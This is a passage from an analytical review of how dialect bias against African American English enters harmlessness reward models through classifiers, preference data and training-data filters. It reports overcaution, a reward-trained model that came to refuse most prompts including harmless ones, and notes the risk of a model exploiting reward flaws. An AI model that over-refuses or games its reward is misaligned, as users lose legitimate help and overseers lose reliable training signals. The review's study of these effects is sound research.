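The AAE penalty $d$ doesn't affect the comparison when both replies are in AAE or both are in SAE, because it applies to both or neither. If only the first reply is in AAE, the difference in scores becomes $q_1 - q_2 - d$, where $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the scores without the penalty. For two equally good replies and a penalty of 0.5 points, the reward model's formula gives the AAE reply a 38% chance of being preferred instead of 50%. A reward model trained on many such pairs would learn to score AAE about half a point lower.

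A reward model can therefore learn a direct penalty for AAE from human judgements only when the two replies being compared differ in dialect, or at least in features associated with it, such as swearing. Such pairs are probably uncommon, since AAE is scarce in preference data. This scarcity limits how much bias the labels can pass on, but it also leaves few examples that could correct a bias from other sources.

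The user's dialect could matter too. Ouyang and colleagues' labellers read many prompts written by customers. A labeller who mistook a friendly AAE prompt for a hostile one might prefer a cautious reply, and the reward model could then learn to favour caution with AAE speakers. Such a mistake is much less likely in Bai and colleagues' data, because the worker who chose between the replies had also written the prompt.

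Both projects also discarded close comparisons. Bai and colleagues kept a comparison only if the worker expressed more than the weakest available preference. Ouyang and colleagues encouraged labellers to mark similar replies as ties, and dropped the ties when training the reward model. This filtering would often have removed comparisons in which a worker slightly disliked the AAE in one of two otherwise equal replies, but it would have kept those in which a worker reacted strongly to a swear word.

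### Do raters' backgrounds change their safety judgements?

Researchers have begun to study how people of different backgrounds judge the safety of AI output. In one part of the *DICES Dataset* (2023), 123 people rated each of 350 conversations between a person and a chatbot. Having many ratings per conversation lets researchers see whether groups disagree, which a single label or a majority vote would hide.

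A larger part of DICES contains 990 conversations in which people tried to provoke the chatbot. *SimBench* (2025) reports that 173 raters from the US and India judged these conversations, with an average of 72 responses per question. One question asked whether the last reply was unsafe "for any reason", with examples including slurs, violence and false claims. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) counts only 119 raters, perhaps because it leaves out raters flagged for poor-quality work. Fifteen of the 119 were Black, which is a small group for studying differences among them, such as whether they speak AAE.

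Raters' backgrounds seem to matter for AI-generated images. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), women gave higher harm scores than men, and white and non-white annotators also differed. The racial difference was small, but it stayed almost the same when the researchers removed images that depicted race or nationality, so it was not just a reaction to seeing one's own group. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) found that a diverse group of raters scored some images differently from automatic safety classifiers. But both studies used images, so they can't show how raters react to a chatbot's dialect.

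*My LLM might Mimic AAE* (2025) comes closer. Black American annotators read AAE texts, some of them written by language models, and judged whether each would be offensive coming from a chatbot. On average, they disagreed that the texts would be offensive and that they could seem to mock how some Black Americans speak. This suggests that a chatbot's use of AAE is not offensive in itself to many Black readers. However, the annotators judged single texts, and the results don't show how the mostly white or Southeast Asian labellers behind the early preference data would have reacted.

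None of these studies asked people to choose the more harmful of two replies that differed only in dialect. Researchers could easily test this by showing raters pairs of replies with the same meaning, one in AAE and one in SAE, and telling only some raters about the dialect, as in the 2019 experiment. They would need AAE speakers to check the pairs first, and would have to test replies with and without swearing separately.

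Until someone runs that test, the best guess is that preference data contains some of the same bias as toxicity labels, but to a lesser degree. The misreading of casual swearing is most likely to carry over, because labellers in both settings had reason to count swear words as harmful. There is less reason to expect bias against AAE grammar and spelling, because most preference pairs probably contain no AAE.

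## By what routes can a classifier's bias reach a harmlessness reward?

Bias against AAE can get into a harmlessness reward in four ways:

- Developers use a toxicity classifier as the reward, or a guard model, which is a language model trained to label prompts or replies as safe or unsafe.
- A classifier or language model picks the better reply in each preference pair.
- People pick the better reply, and misread AAE as toxicity annotators do.
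- Developers build the reward model from a language model that saw little AAE because a filter had removed it.

Developers have described using classifiers, guard models, human judgements and filtered text in these ways. Their descriptions rarely show whether dialect bias reaches the reward as a result. If it does, even a small difference in score can strongly affect a chatbot's replies, but only when the difference is between replies to the same prompt. A penalty applied equally to every reply to an AAE speaker has no effect on training.

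### Using a classifier as the reward

The simplest method is to reward a language model for text that a toxicity classifier rates as harmless. Faal, Schmitt and Yu (2022) did this in *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models*, using a classifier trained on comments from Google's Jigsaw unit, which also runs Perspective API.

Guard models can also supply the reward. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes using the team's guard model to train a small language model, Qwen3-4B. In one version, the whole reward came from the guard model. A reply earned 1 point if the guard model labelled both the reply and any reasoning before it as safe, and 0 otherwise, including when the label was "controversial", the middle of the guard model's three labels.

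This reward made the model refuse almost everything. With reasoning switched off, refusals rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. The test set had 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones, so if the 96.6% covers the whole set, the model refused at least 135 of the harmless prompts.

The team's second version added a model that scores helpfulness. An unsafe reply scored −10 at most and a refusal −5 at most, while other replies kept their helpfulness score. Refusals fell to 5.3%. WildGuard, a separate guard model, rated 98.1% of the replies as safe, up from 64.7% before training.

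If the guard model wrongly labelled a helpful AAE reply as unsafe, that reply would score no more than −10, while a polite refusal could score −5. The same answer in SAE could score higher than either. Training would then push the language model towards SAE, or towards refusing if the guard model labelled every real answer as unsafe.

It is unclear whether Qwen3Guard makes this mistake. The Qwen team says the model supports 119 languages and dialects, but does not separate AAE from SAE in the English results it reports. All the training prompts came from collections of harmful requests, so the experiment provides little evidence about ordinary conversations with AAE speakers.

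DeepSeek, another Chinese company, built a safety reward model that closely resembles a toxicity classifier. As described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company collected 106,000 prompts with replies written by language models and labelled "safe" or "unsafe" under a set of guidelines. It then trained the reward model to tell safe replies from unsafe ones, looking at one reply at a time. (DeepSeek's helpfulness reward model learned from pairs of replies instead.)

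Guard models do not always work well as rewards. *RUBAS* (2026) compares rewards for training AI agents, which are language models that use software tools. Training with a guard model as the reward failed on one model, GLM-4.7-Flash, whose output became degenerate. Training stayed stable when the researchers scored replies against several written criteria.

### Letting a classifier or language model pick the better reply

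NVIDIA used a content-safety classifier to build preference data for its model *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025). Five open-source models wrote candidate replies. For harmless prompts, the chosen reply was one the classifier had rated safe, and the rejected reply was an unnecessary refusal. For harmful prompts, the rejected replies were unsafe, some of them identified by the classifier.

If a classifier used this way over-flags AAE, fewer harmless AAE replies will appear among the chosen replies, and some may appear among the rejected ones. The reward model would then learn the classifier's mistakes as if they were preferences. Someone who examined only the finished reward model might never find out that a classifier was involved.

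NVIDIA's method also trains the reward model to give unnecessary refusals low scores. This protects AAE speakers, but only if the developer recognises their prompts as harmless.

The same kind of classifier can affect earlier training. NVIDIA used one to filter the safety training examples for *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), removing replies it flagged as unsafe. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 241 papers, reports that researchers have also used Perspective API's scores as training labels for methods that steer language models away from toxic text.

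Some developers instead give a language model written rules and have it grade the replies. For *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google combined a reward model trained on human preferences with a "critic", a language model that grades replies against set criteria. The company Reflection used a language-model judge for safety training, according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). *SAVeR²* (2026) gives its grader guidelines for scoring both the reasoning and the final answer.

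Written rules could prevent some of the mistakes that toxicity annotators make. For example, a developer could tell a language model grader that casual swearing is harmless, or that dialect should not affect the score. But the model still has to interpret the rules, and it may misread AAE as people do.

The wording of the scoring rules can also carry a classifier's bias into the reward. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) includes a template for judging replies to "potentially harmful" requests. A refusal scores 1 and a reply that provides harmful content scores 0, but the template has no category for a full answer to a harmless request. If someone used this template on a harmless AAE request that a filter had flagged by mistake, a refusal would score 1.

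Reflection tried to avoid this problem by including harmless, borderline and harmful requests in Beam's safety training. The training raised refusals of harmful requests by 8.3% in relative terms, but it also reduced compliance with harmless ones by 10.5%. A later training stage recovered most of the lost compliance. These figures are averages, so they don't show whether compliance fell more for AAE speakers.

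### Human judgements and filtered text

Human judgements still matter in newer systems. Google, for example, used them for Gemini 2.5. The evidence that these judgements are biased against African American English (AAE) is indirect, because it comes from people labelling single posts for toxicity.

Data collected to train one model can also be used to train others. A table in *TRACE* (2026) lists HH-RLHF, the public version of Bai and colleagues' comparisons, among the training data for two sets of guard models, the first three generations of Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma. The table does not show whether the companies reused the crowdworkers' judgements or only the conversations. Reusing only the conversations would not pass on the workers' opinions of which reply was worse.

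Filtered text could affect the reward model before it is trained on any preference data. Developers often start with the language model they plan to train and add a layer that outputs a score, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization*. DeepSeek's reward models likewise have the same architecture as DeepSeek-R1, with an added part that outputs the score. A reward model built this way starts with whatever the original language model learned about AAE.

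Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues found 29 papers that used Perspective API to filter training data, and Google applied a safety filter to Gemini 2.5's training text. If a filter removes a disproportionate amount of AAE, a reward model built on the remaining text may handle the dialect poorly.

But a reward model that interprets AAE poorly could score AAE replies too high as often as too low, which would make training noisier without systematically discouraging AAE. To discourage AAE systematically, the model must also associate unfamiliar language with harm or poor quality. This extra condition makes filtered text the most speculative of the four routes.

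### What developers do not disclose

To trace bias through any of these routes, researchers would need to know who labelled the data, what instructions they had, and how the finished reward model scores matching AAE and SAE replies. Published descriptions usually omit some of this. DeepSeek's account of its safety reward model, for example, does not identify the annotators, and Google mentions "pre-defined rubrics" for Gemini 2.5's critic without reproducing them. *TRACE* lists "in-house data" for every version of Llama Guard but gives no sample count for any version after the first.

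Researchers could measure Perspective API's bias against African American English, but Jigsaw never documented who its annotators were or how they worked. Hartmann and colleagues therefore conclude that outsiders cannot tell whether the bias came from the annotators, their instructions or the texts they saw.

Jigsaw also retrained the model without announcing every update. When other researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way. A language model trained with a reward based on the earlier version could therefore have learned something different from one trained with a reward based on the later version. Jigsaw plans to shut the service down at the end of 2026, after which nobody will be able to repeat the old measurements.

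Jigsaw was still more open than most of its competitors, and published evaluations of its own model's bias. Perspective API's faults are well documented partly because of that openness, so less documented services are not necessarily fairer.

### How a score gap becomes behaviour

Suppose a reward model does score AAE replies lower. The effect on the trained model depends on the size of the gap and on $\beta$, the weight of the KL penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$. To find the policy that best balances reward against this penalty, define

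$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities of all replies add up to 1. Solving this equation for $r(x,y)$ and substituting the result into the training objective (average reward minus penalty) gives

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so the objective is highest when the policy equals $\pi^*$. Training therefore multiplies each reply's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescales the results so they sum to 1.

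Consider two harmless replies that are equally good, one in AAE and one in SAE. A toxicity classifier scores the AAE reply 0.30 and the SAE reply 0.10. If the reward is 1 minus the toxicity score, the AAE reply earns 0.70 and the SAE reply 0.90. Training multiplies the odds of the AAE reply by

$$e^{(0.70-0.90)/\beta} = e^{-0.20/\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, this is $e^{-2}$, or about 0.14. If the two replies were equally likely at first, the probability of the AAE reply falls from 50% to about 12%. The classifier would mark neither reply as toxic at the usual threshold of 0.5.

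The table shows how the result changes with $\beta$ and with how often the starting model would write the AAE reply.

| $\beta$ | AAE share after training, starting at 50% | AAE share after training, starting at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 4.1% |
| 0.1 | 12% | 0.7% |
| 0.05 | 2% | 0.1% |

The last column is probably closer to real chatbots, which seldom write AAE unless a user asks for it. The bias would then make AAE replies even rarer, and few users might notice.

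The formula describes the end point of perfect training, and real training stops earlier. DeepSeek set its KL coefficient to 0.001, as Bai and colleagues had done, and with a gap of 0.20 the formula would give the AAE reply a probability near zero. But DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps of its final training stage, partly because longer use could lead the model to exploit flaws in the reward. The scale of the reward also matters, since a gap of 0.20 means much less if scores typically range from −10 to 10.

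A developer can get a similar effect without retraining the language model. In *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation*, Troshin, Niculae and Fokkens (2024) added a reward model's score to the language model's score for each possible next word. This multiplies the word's probability by an exponential of the reward, much as training does for whole replies. They trained one of their reward models on Jigsaw's toxicity labels, so any dialect bias in those labels could affect the language model's choice of each word.

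#### Pass-or-fail rewards

If the reward is instead either 1 or 0, the two replies earn the same reward if the guard model passes both. Only replies that it flags earn less.

Suppose half of a model's replies are in AAE, all of them are harmless, and a guard model flags 20% of the AAE replies and 5% of the SAE ones. With $\beta = 0.1$, the formula almost eliminates the flagged replies but leaves the balance among the others unchanged. The AAE share becomes about

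$$\frac{0.80}{0.80 + 0.95} \approx 46\%.$$

The overall share of AAE replies falls only slightly from 50%, but the AAE in the remaining replies is different. If the guard model flags replies for casual swearing or particular AAE phrases, the trained model will stop using that language. A count of AAE replies would not show most of this change.

#### When small gaps matter as much as large ones

Some training methods make the size of the gap less important. DeepSeek used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model writes several replies to the same prompt and training compares their rewards. Reply $i$ gets the adjusted score

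$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean of the group's rewards}}{\text{standard deviation of the group's rewards}}.$$

DeepSeek used groups of 16 replies. If eight AAE replies in a group earned 0.70 each and eight SAE replies earned 0.90 each, the mean would be 0.80 and the standard deviation 0.10, so the adjusted scores would be −1 for AAE and +1 for SAE. The adjusted scores would be the same if the AAE replies had earned 0.89 instead.

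A small but consistent bias can therefore affect training as much as a large one when the replies are otherwise equal. Real replies also differ in quality, which increases the standard deviation of their rewards and reduces the effect of a small dialect gap.

### Which penalties cancel out?

Bias against the user's dialect does not always affect training. Suppose a reward model takes 0.20 points off every reply to an AAE prompt, whatever the reply contains. Write this penalty as $f(x)$, since it depends only on the prompt. When the reward model compares two replies to the same prompt, both lose $f(x)$ and the penalty cancels, as it does when labellers compare two AAE replies. Training the reward model on such pairs can therefore neither introduce the penalty nor correct it. The penalty does not change the best policy either, because it multiplies the weight of every reply by $e^{-f(x)/\beta}$,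 and dividing by $Z(x)$ removes that factor. Rafailov and colleagues state both results for any two reward functions that differ only by a term depending on the prompt. GRPO has the same property, since taking 0.20 off every reward in a group also takes 0.20 off the mean, leaving each reward's difference from the mean unchanged.

The Qwen team generated eight replies to each prompt and dropped the prompt if all eight were safe or all were unsafe, because there was nothing to learn from comparing them. *C-Instrument* (2026), which uses GRPO to train a guard model, also drops groups of answers that all agree.

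A classifier that over-flags AAE *prompts* therefore does not, by itself, teach a chatbot to treat AAE speakers worse, but it can cause other harm. If a guard model marks every reply to an AAE prompt as unsafe, the developer may drop the prompt, and the chatbot can't learn from it. A developer might also use the classifier to remove prompts from the training data or to block users' messages. Neither use compares replies to the same prompt, so the penalty does not cancel out.

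DeepSeek's safety reward model could learn such a penalty, because DeepSeek trained it on single replies. If annotators had labelled most replies to AAE prompts "unsafe", the reward model could lower its training error by treating an AAE prompt as evidence that the reply was unsafe. The penalty would still cancel when DeepSeek trained the chatbot if it was the same for every reply.

#### When the bias survives

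Bias affects the chatbot when it changes the difference between replies' scores. This happens when one reply is in AAE and another is in SAE, as in the example with scores of 0.30 and 0.10. It also happens when the user's dialect changes which reply looks harmful, even if the chatbot always writes in SAE.

For example, an AAE speaker might ask, "How do I beat his ass at chess?", meaning only "How do I beat him at chess?" A reward model that misreads the question as a threat may penalise chess advice but not a refusal. Suppose the scores are as follows:

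| User's question | Chess advice | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| "How do I beat him at chess?" | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| "How do I beat his ass at chess?" | 0.50 | 0.60 |

If advice and refusal are equally likely before training and $\beta$ is 0.1, the trained model refuses the first question about 12% of the time and the second about 73% of the time. The rates differ because the reward model scores the advice 0.30 points lower on the second question but doesn't lower the refusal's score. If it lowered both scores by 0.30 points, the trained model would refuse both questions equally often.

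This may be the more serious problem for AAE speakers, since many will write to a chatbot in AAE but never ask it to reply in AAE. It is also harder to test. Researchers would need to score an answer and a refusal for both versions of a question, and check whether the gap between the two scores changes with dialect. A lower average score for AAE prompts is not enough to show that training would cause more refusals.

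### Is a harmlessness reward model really a toxicity classifier?

One objection is that toxicity classifiers and harmlessness reward models do different jobs. A toxicity classifier rates whether a post is rude or hateful, while a harmlessness reward model mainly rates whether a chatbot's reply could help someone do harm. A text can be harmful without being rude, such as a polite recipe for a bomb, or rude without being harmful, such as a friendly message full of swear words. Toxicity classifiers also usually take only a short text as input, while a reward model can take the user's request as well.

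Because of these differences, a reward model doesn't necessarily flag AAE twice as often, as the toxicity classifiers of 2019 did. Developers have also taken steps that could reduce such errors. The Qwen team paired unsafe prompts with safe ones of similar form, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", so that Qwen3Guard would not learn to treat harmless words as warning signs. Similar pairs in AAE might reduce dialect bias, but the team does not describe making any.

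However, judging harmlessness overlaps with detecting toxicity. Qwen3Guard's safety policy covers weapons, crime and self-harm, but it also counts "offensive language", insults and hate speech as unethical. Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers looked for toxic language as well as dangerous advice. A reward model that has to recognise offensive replies has the same problem as a toxicity classifier when the text contains a casual swear word or a reclaimed slur.

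Replacing human annotators with language models does not necessarily remove the bias either. Qwen models produced many of Qwen3Guard's labels by voting. On a set of texts labelled by people, the resulting labels had an F1 score above 0.9, where 1 means perfect agreement. As with toxicity classifiers, a high overall score can hide frequent mistakes on AAE, especially any that the human labellers shared.

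The objection is strongest for rewards that cover only dangerous information, because tone and swearing should matter little there. It is weakest for rewards that also penalise offensive language, especially if a toxicity classifier or guard model supplies the score.

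## What do toxicity and quality filters remove from training data?

The word list that Google used to clean C4, a large collection of web text, removed 42% of the documents that the dialect-alignment classifier marked as African American English (AAE), but only 6.2% of those it marked as white-aligned. Most newer filters also give AAE-marked web pages lower scores. But native speakers who read a sample of the AAE-marked documents found AAE in fewer than half, so it is uncertain how much AAE the filters remove. Nobody appears to have tested whether removing it makes a later reward model worse on AAE.

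### How each kind of filter can drop AAE

Before developers train a language model with rewards, it learns from an enormous body of text in a stage called pretraining. Much of this text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that includes junk, abuse and pornography, so developers filter it. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) surveyed 55 technical reports and found eight strategies for removing harmful content.

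The crudest filter is a word blocklist, which removes every document that contains a listed word, regardless of the document's length or the word's meaning in context. Dodge, Sap and colleagues report in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) that C4's list began as a way to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions. The list includes "sex", "porn" and the "-a" spelling of the n-word, so even one friendly use removes a page.

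Developers also discard documents that a toxicity classifier scores above a threshold, so over-flagging removes harmless AAE.

Quality classifiers instead keep text that resembles a sample of good writing. For GPT-3, that sample was Wikipedia, books and selected web pages. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a filter modelled on Wikipedia mainly preserves SAE. An AAE post with no rude words could be filtered out just because it doesn't read like an encyclopedia.

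Language identifiers estimate the probability that a page is in English. C4 kept only pages with a probability of at least 0.99, and spellings such as "iont" or "talmbout" might push a page below that. Filter thresholds vary widely. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a collection of openly licensed text, sets an extremely low threshold for the quality classifier it applies to web pages, to remove only noisy text.

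Developers often run several filters in a row. Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Data Management For Training Large Language Models*, give the usual order as quality filtering, deduplication and toxicity filtering. Small differences in how much each filter removes from each dialect can then add up. If three filters each independently removed 20% of AAE and 5% of SAE, 51% of the AAE and 86% of the SAE would remain. Real filters often flag the same pages, which would make the combined loss smaller.

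### The C4 word list

Dodge and colleagues were the first to measure this. They rebuilt C4 with and without the word list and assigned each document to the most probable of the dialect-alignment classifier's four categories. The list removed 42% of African American English (AAE) documents and 32% of Hispanic-aligned documents, compared with 6.2% of white-aligned documents and 7.2% of those in the fourth category. After filtering, 97.8% of documents were white-aligned and 0.07% were AAE.

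Dodge and colleagues took 100,000 documents that the list had removed and sorted them into 50 groups by topic. Only 16 groups, holding 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others covered science, medicine, law and politics. The researchers recommend against using blocklists on web text at all.

Deas and colleagues later counted AAE documents in both versions of C4:

- Marked as AAE: 447,032 without the list and 280,604 with it, a fall of about 37%
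- All documents: 395 million without the list and 365 million with it, a fall of about 8%

The 37% is a little lower than Dodge and colleagues' 42%, but in both counts the list removed AAE-marked documents several times as often as other text.

A second classifier, built to detect grammar, found every AAE feature less often after filtering with the list. Leaving out "is" or "are" was the most common feature before filtering but much less prominent afterwards.

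### How much AAE is in other collections?

Deas and colleagues examined 12 collections in all, counting C4 once. For the four largest they used samples.

| Collection | Documents | Share marked as AAE |
|---|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 (sample) | 20.8 billion | 0.18% |
| Dolma | 2.5 billion | 0.12% |
| RefinedWeb | 968 million | 0.12% |
| C4 without the word list | 395 million | 0.11% |
| The Pile | 140 million | 0.08% |
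| C4 | 365 million | 0.07% |
| OpenWebText | 8 million | 0.03% |
| Dolmino-mix | 165 million | 0.03% |
| FineWeb (sample) | 48.6 billion | 0.03% |
| Olmo-mix (sample) | 3.1 billion | 0.02% |
| DCLM-Baseline (sample) | 3.2 billion | 0.01% |
| RedPajama | 968 million | 0.007% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.8 billion | 0.0009% |

FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only highly educational pages, has the lowest share of AAE documents, and the lightly filtered RedPajama-v2 has the highest. This is consistent with stricter filters removing more AAE, but the collections also draw on different sources. The sampled figures are also unreliable. Deas and colleagues report a share of 0.18% for RedPajama-v2, but their count of 684,099 AAE documents in a sample of 176 million gives 0.39%. For Olmo-mix, they report 0.02%, but their counts give 0.13%. They may have averaged over files of different sizes.

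Deas and colleagues conclude that AAE is underrepresented compared with the US population. That doesn't show how much AAE the filters remove, because many AAE speakers write in SAE online, and Dodge and colleagues estimate that only about half of C4's pages are hosted in the US. The two versions of C4 are a better comparison, since they differ only in whether the word list was applied.

### How much of the marked text is really AAE?

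Deas and colleagues had three native AAE speakers, all with some training in linguistics, check 1,054 C4 texts that the dialect-alignment classifier had marked. The annotators looked for AAE features in any part of each text.

| Classifier's probability of AAE | C4 documents | Share with AAE features |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 41,930 | 44.7% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 12,913 | 36.3% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 4,319 | 36.7% |
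| 0.8 to 0.9 | 922 | 30.9% |
| Above 0.9 | 120 | 23.0% |

The share of documents that contained AAE mostly fell as the classifier's confidence rose, whereas it would have risen if the classifier worked well on web pages. Many of the documents it misclassified were lists of search terms or artists' names, such as Lil Wayne. Because the classifier counts single words, a page full of such names can score highly without containing a sentence of AAE.

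The average share, weighted by the number of documents in each row, is about 42%. If that share held for all 280,604 documents marked as AAE in C4, the true count would be about 118,000, or 0.03% of the collection. But the table covers only about 60,000 documents. The rest presumably had probabilities below 0.5, and the annotators checked none of them. The classifier can also miss AAE, for example in a news story that is mostly SAE but quotes an AAE speaker, so the true count could be higher or lower than this estimate.

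The check casts less doubt on the finding about the word list. Annotators found AAE more often in the marked documents that the list had removed than in those it had kept. If this pattern holds across C4, the list removed more than 37% of the real AAE that the classifier had found. This inference depends on a small sample, since the list had removed only about a quarter of the checked texts.

The African American English (AAE) that remained after filtering was often a poor example of how people speak. Annotators judged that 51% of the texts in which they found AAE features in the filtered C4 were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Most of these looked machine-written, and others were companies' social media posts, such as one with the line "Ball out by clicking the link below." About 12% of the documents marked as AAE in the filtered C4 shared a run of at least eight tokens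 (words or parts of words) with hip-hop lyrics.

The word list also removed some text that AAE speakers object to, so dropping it would bring that text back along with harmless AAE. Annotators more often judged texts stereotyping, or inappropriate for a chatbot to produce, in the version of C4 made without the list. Even with the list, they judged 28.9% of the AAE texts inappropriate and 24.5% stereotyping, although they rarely agreed on which ones. The list missed some of these texts because of spellings such as "fuk".

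### Do newer filters favour SAE?

Deas and colleagues also tested 16 filters that developers have used or studied, including a language identifier, the toxicity classifier used for Dolma, and many quality filters. Some of the quality filters use a language model to rate each text.

They ran the filters on RedPajama-v2 pages with at least an 80% probability of being AAE, and on an equal number with at least an 80% probability of being white-aligned. To compare filters that use different scales, they converted each score to

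$$z = \frac{\text{score} - \text{mean}}{\text{standard deviation}},$$

arranged so that a higher $z$ means the filter is more likely to keep the page. On average, 13 of the 16 filters scored the AAE pages lower, including the language identifier and the toxicity classifier. The three exceptions included two filters trained to favour text like Wikipedia, which is surprising if such filters mainly preserve SAE.

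However, native speakers found AAE in fewer than a third of the C4 documents with probabilities above 80%. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, most of the pages labeled as AAE in this test contained no AAE, and a quality filter that rejects a list of artists' names is working properly. The test also compares average scores, which don't show how many pages a developer would remove at a given threshold.

In a second test, Deas and colleagues used texts of known origin: hip-hop lyrics, AAE tweets and transcripts of conversations with AAE speakers. Eleven filters favoured the conversations over both other sources, and 12 favoured the tweets over the lyrics. There were no SAE conversations, lyrics or tweets for comparison, so this test can't show bias against AAE. It does suggest that AAE is most likely to pass a filter when it is everyday speech. But such transcripts are scarce online, and Deas and colleagues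 suspect that the choice of sources affects AAE's share more than the filters do.

### What does toxicity filtering cost a model?

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, measured how toxicity filtering affects models by training them from scratch. Each model had 1.5 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The researchers started with a version of C4 without the word-list filter, scored its documents with Perspective API and removed those that scored above a threshold. They then fine-tuned each model to recognise toxic text and to answer questions, so that any differences would come from pretraining. The table shows changes relative to a model trained on the unfiltered text.

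| Perspective API threshold | Text kept | Recognising toxicity | Producing toxicity | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 98% | −0.7% | 0.0% | +0.2% |
| 0.7 | 86% | −1.6% | −23.8% | −1.2% |
| 0.5 | 76% | −1.8% | −35.0% | −2.0% |
| 0.3 | 61% | −5.2% | −52.1% | −2.7% |

Stricter filtering made the models less toxic but also worse at recognising toxicity. The largest drop in recognition, from 84.2 to 75.6, was on a set of examples designed to be hard for hate-speech classifiers. The C4 word list removed 21% of the text and reduced recognition by 1.8%, about as much as filtering at a threshold of 0.5 did.

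Less training text can't fully explain the loss. When Longpre and colleagues used a quality filter to remove more than half of C4, the model became 1.8% better at recognising toxicity. Removing the 8% of documents with the *lowest* toxicity scores also improved recognition by 1.4%.

The drop in toxic output may be overstated, because Perspective API both filtered the training text and scored the models' output. A model that had only stopped writing harmless AAE would also score as less toxic. The recognition tests did not separate AAE from SAE, so they don't show whether the extra mistakes affect AAE speakers.

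Developers might be able to relax the quality filters that remove AAE without hurting model performance much. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compared models trained on filtered and unfiltered versions of Common Crawl and concluded that pretraining is "surprisingly resilient". It is unclear how widely this holds, because Longpre and colleagues found that quality filtering improved most results.

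### Could filtering make a reward model worse on AAE?

Longpre and colleagues built their toxicity recognisers from pretrained language models, as developers do with many reward models. Their results show that filtering can weaken a model in ways that later training does not repair. There is also evidence that reward models inherit values from the language models they start from, though neither finding concerns African American English.

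Dodge and colleagues predict that models trained on text with little minority English will perform poorly on it, but did not train any. Welbl and colleagues did train language models on toxicity-filtered text, and Wang and colleagues cite that work as evidence that such filtering marginalises minority dialects. This evidence does not cover the step from a language model to a reward model.

Filtering could make a reward model's scores for African American English (AAE) lower as well as less reliable. A word list removes both friendly and hostile uses of a word. A model trained on the remaining text may not be trained on many examples of that word until it reaches the harmlessness data, which crowdworkers produced by trying to provoke abuse. It could then learn to treat the word as a sign of harm because its training data included few friendly uses.

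A tiny share of an enormous collection can still be a lot of text. Dolma contains 3.1 million documents marked as AAE. If 42% of them really contain it, that leaves about 1.3 million, which might be enough for a model to learn friendly uses too.

The same words may also count against a text at more than one stage. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran four pretraining filters and three guard models on sentences from Common Crawl that mentioned gender or regional origin. Agreement between the C4 word list and Qwen3Guard was 0.50, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of that agreement may be correct, since both are meant to catch sexual content. But two linguistics students who read 500 of the sentences would have kept 88.5% of those a filter had flagged. That sample was chosen to include many sentences on which the filters and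 guard models disagreed, so the figure does not apply to filtered text in general. The study did not test dialect.

To test directly whether filtering biases a reward model, researchers would pretrain one copy of a model on filtered text and another on unfiltered text. They would then train a reward model from each, using the same preference data, and compare their scores for AAE and SAE replies with the same meaning. If only the reward model built on filtered text scored the AAE replies lower than the SAE ones, the filter would be the likely cause. To rule out the effect of having less text, they would also need a third model, pretrained after removing as many documents at random as the filter removed.

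## Do reward models score African American English lower?

Reward models usually score AAE replies lower when a program has rewritten them from SAE. In a 2025 test, all 17 reward models scored these replies lower than the SAE originals, even when the user's prompt was also in AAE. When people had written the AAE, nine of the same models scored it higher than SAE, six scored it lower, and two showed no clear difference. A 2026 study of ten other reward models found gaps in both directions, but it varied the dialect of the user's question rather than the reply. Gaps of that kind can cancel out in training.

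Clumsy translation and odd spelling may explain part of the 2025 result. No published study appears to have tested harmlessness rewards separately or traced a reward model's dialect gap to a toxicity classifier.

### The 2025 test of 17 reward models

Mire and colleagues tested 17 public reward models with about 2 to 20 billion parameters. Twelve were standalone reward models, and five were language models trained with direct preference optimisation. For those five, a reply's score depends on how much more probable the reply is under the trained model than under the same model before that training.

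Most of the texts came from RewardBench, a benchmark for comparing reward models. Each item has a prompt, a better reply and a worse one, and the items cover safety as well as helpfulness. For some items, people judged which reply was better. For others, the benchmark's creators paired a strong language model's reply with a weaker model's and counted the strong model's as better. Mire and colleagues removed items containing computer code, which translation would break, and kept 1,843.

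They translated the prompts and replies into AAE by applying VALUE's grammar rules, then using a program called PhonATe to change spellings to reflect AAE pronunciation, such as "wiff" for "with". AAE-speaking linguistics students had earlier rated PhonATe's output 4.69 out of 5 for keeping the meaning, but only 3.01 for sounding natural.

The study also used 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, most of them the tweets and rewordings collected by Groenwold and colleagues. These texts are not replies to anything, so the researchers left the prompt blank.

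#### How often did the better reply win?

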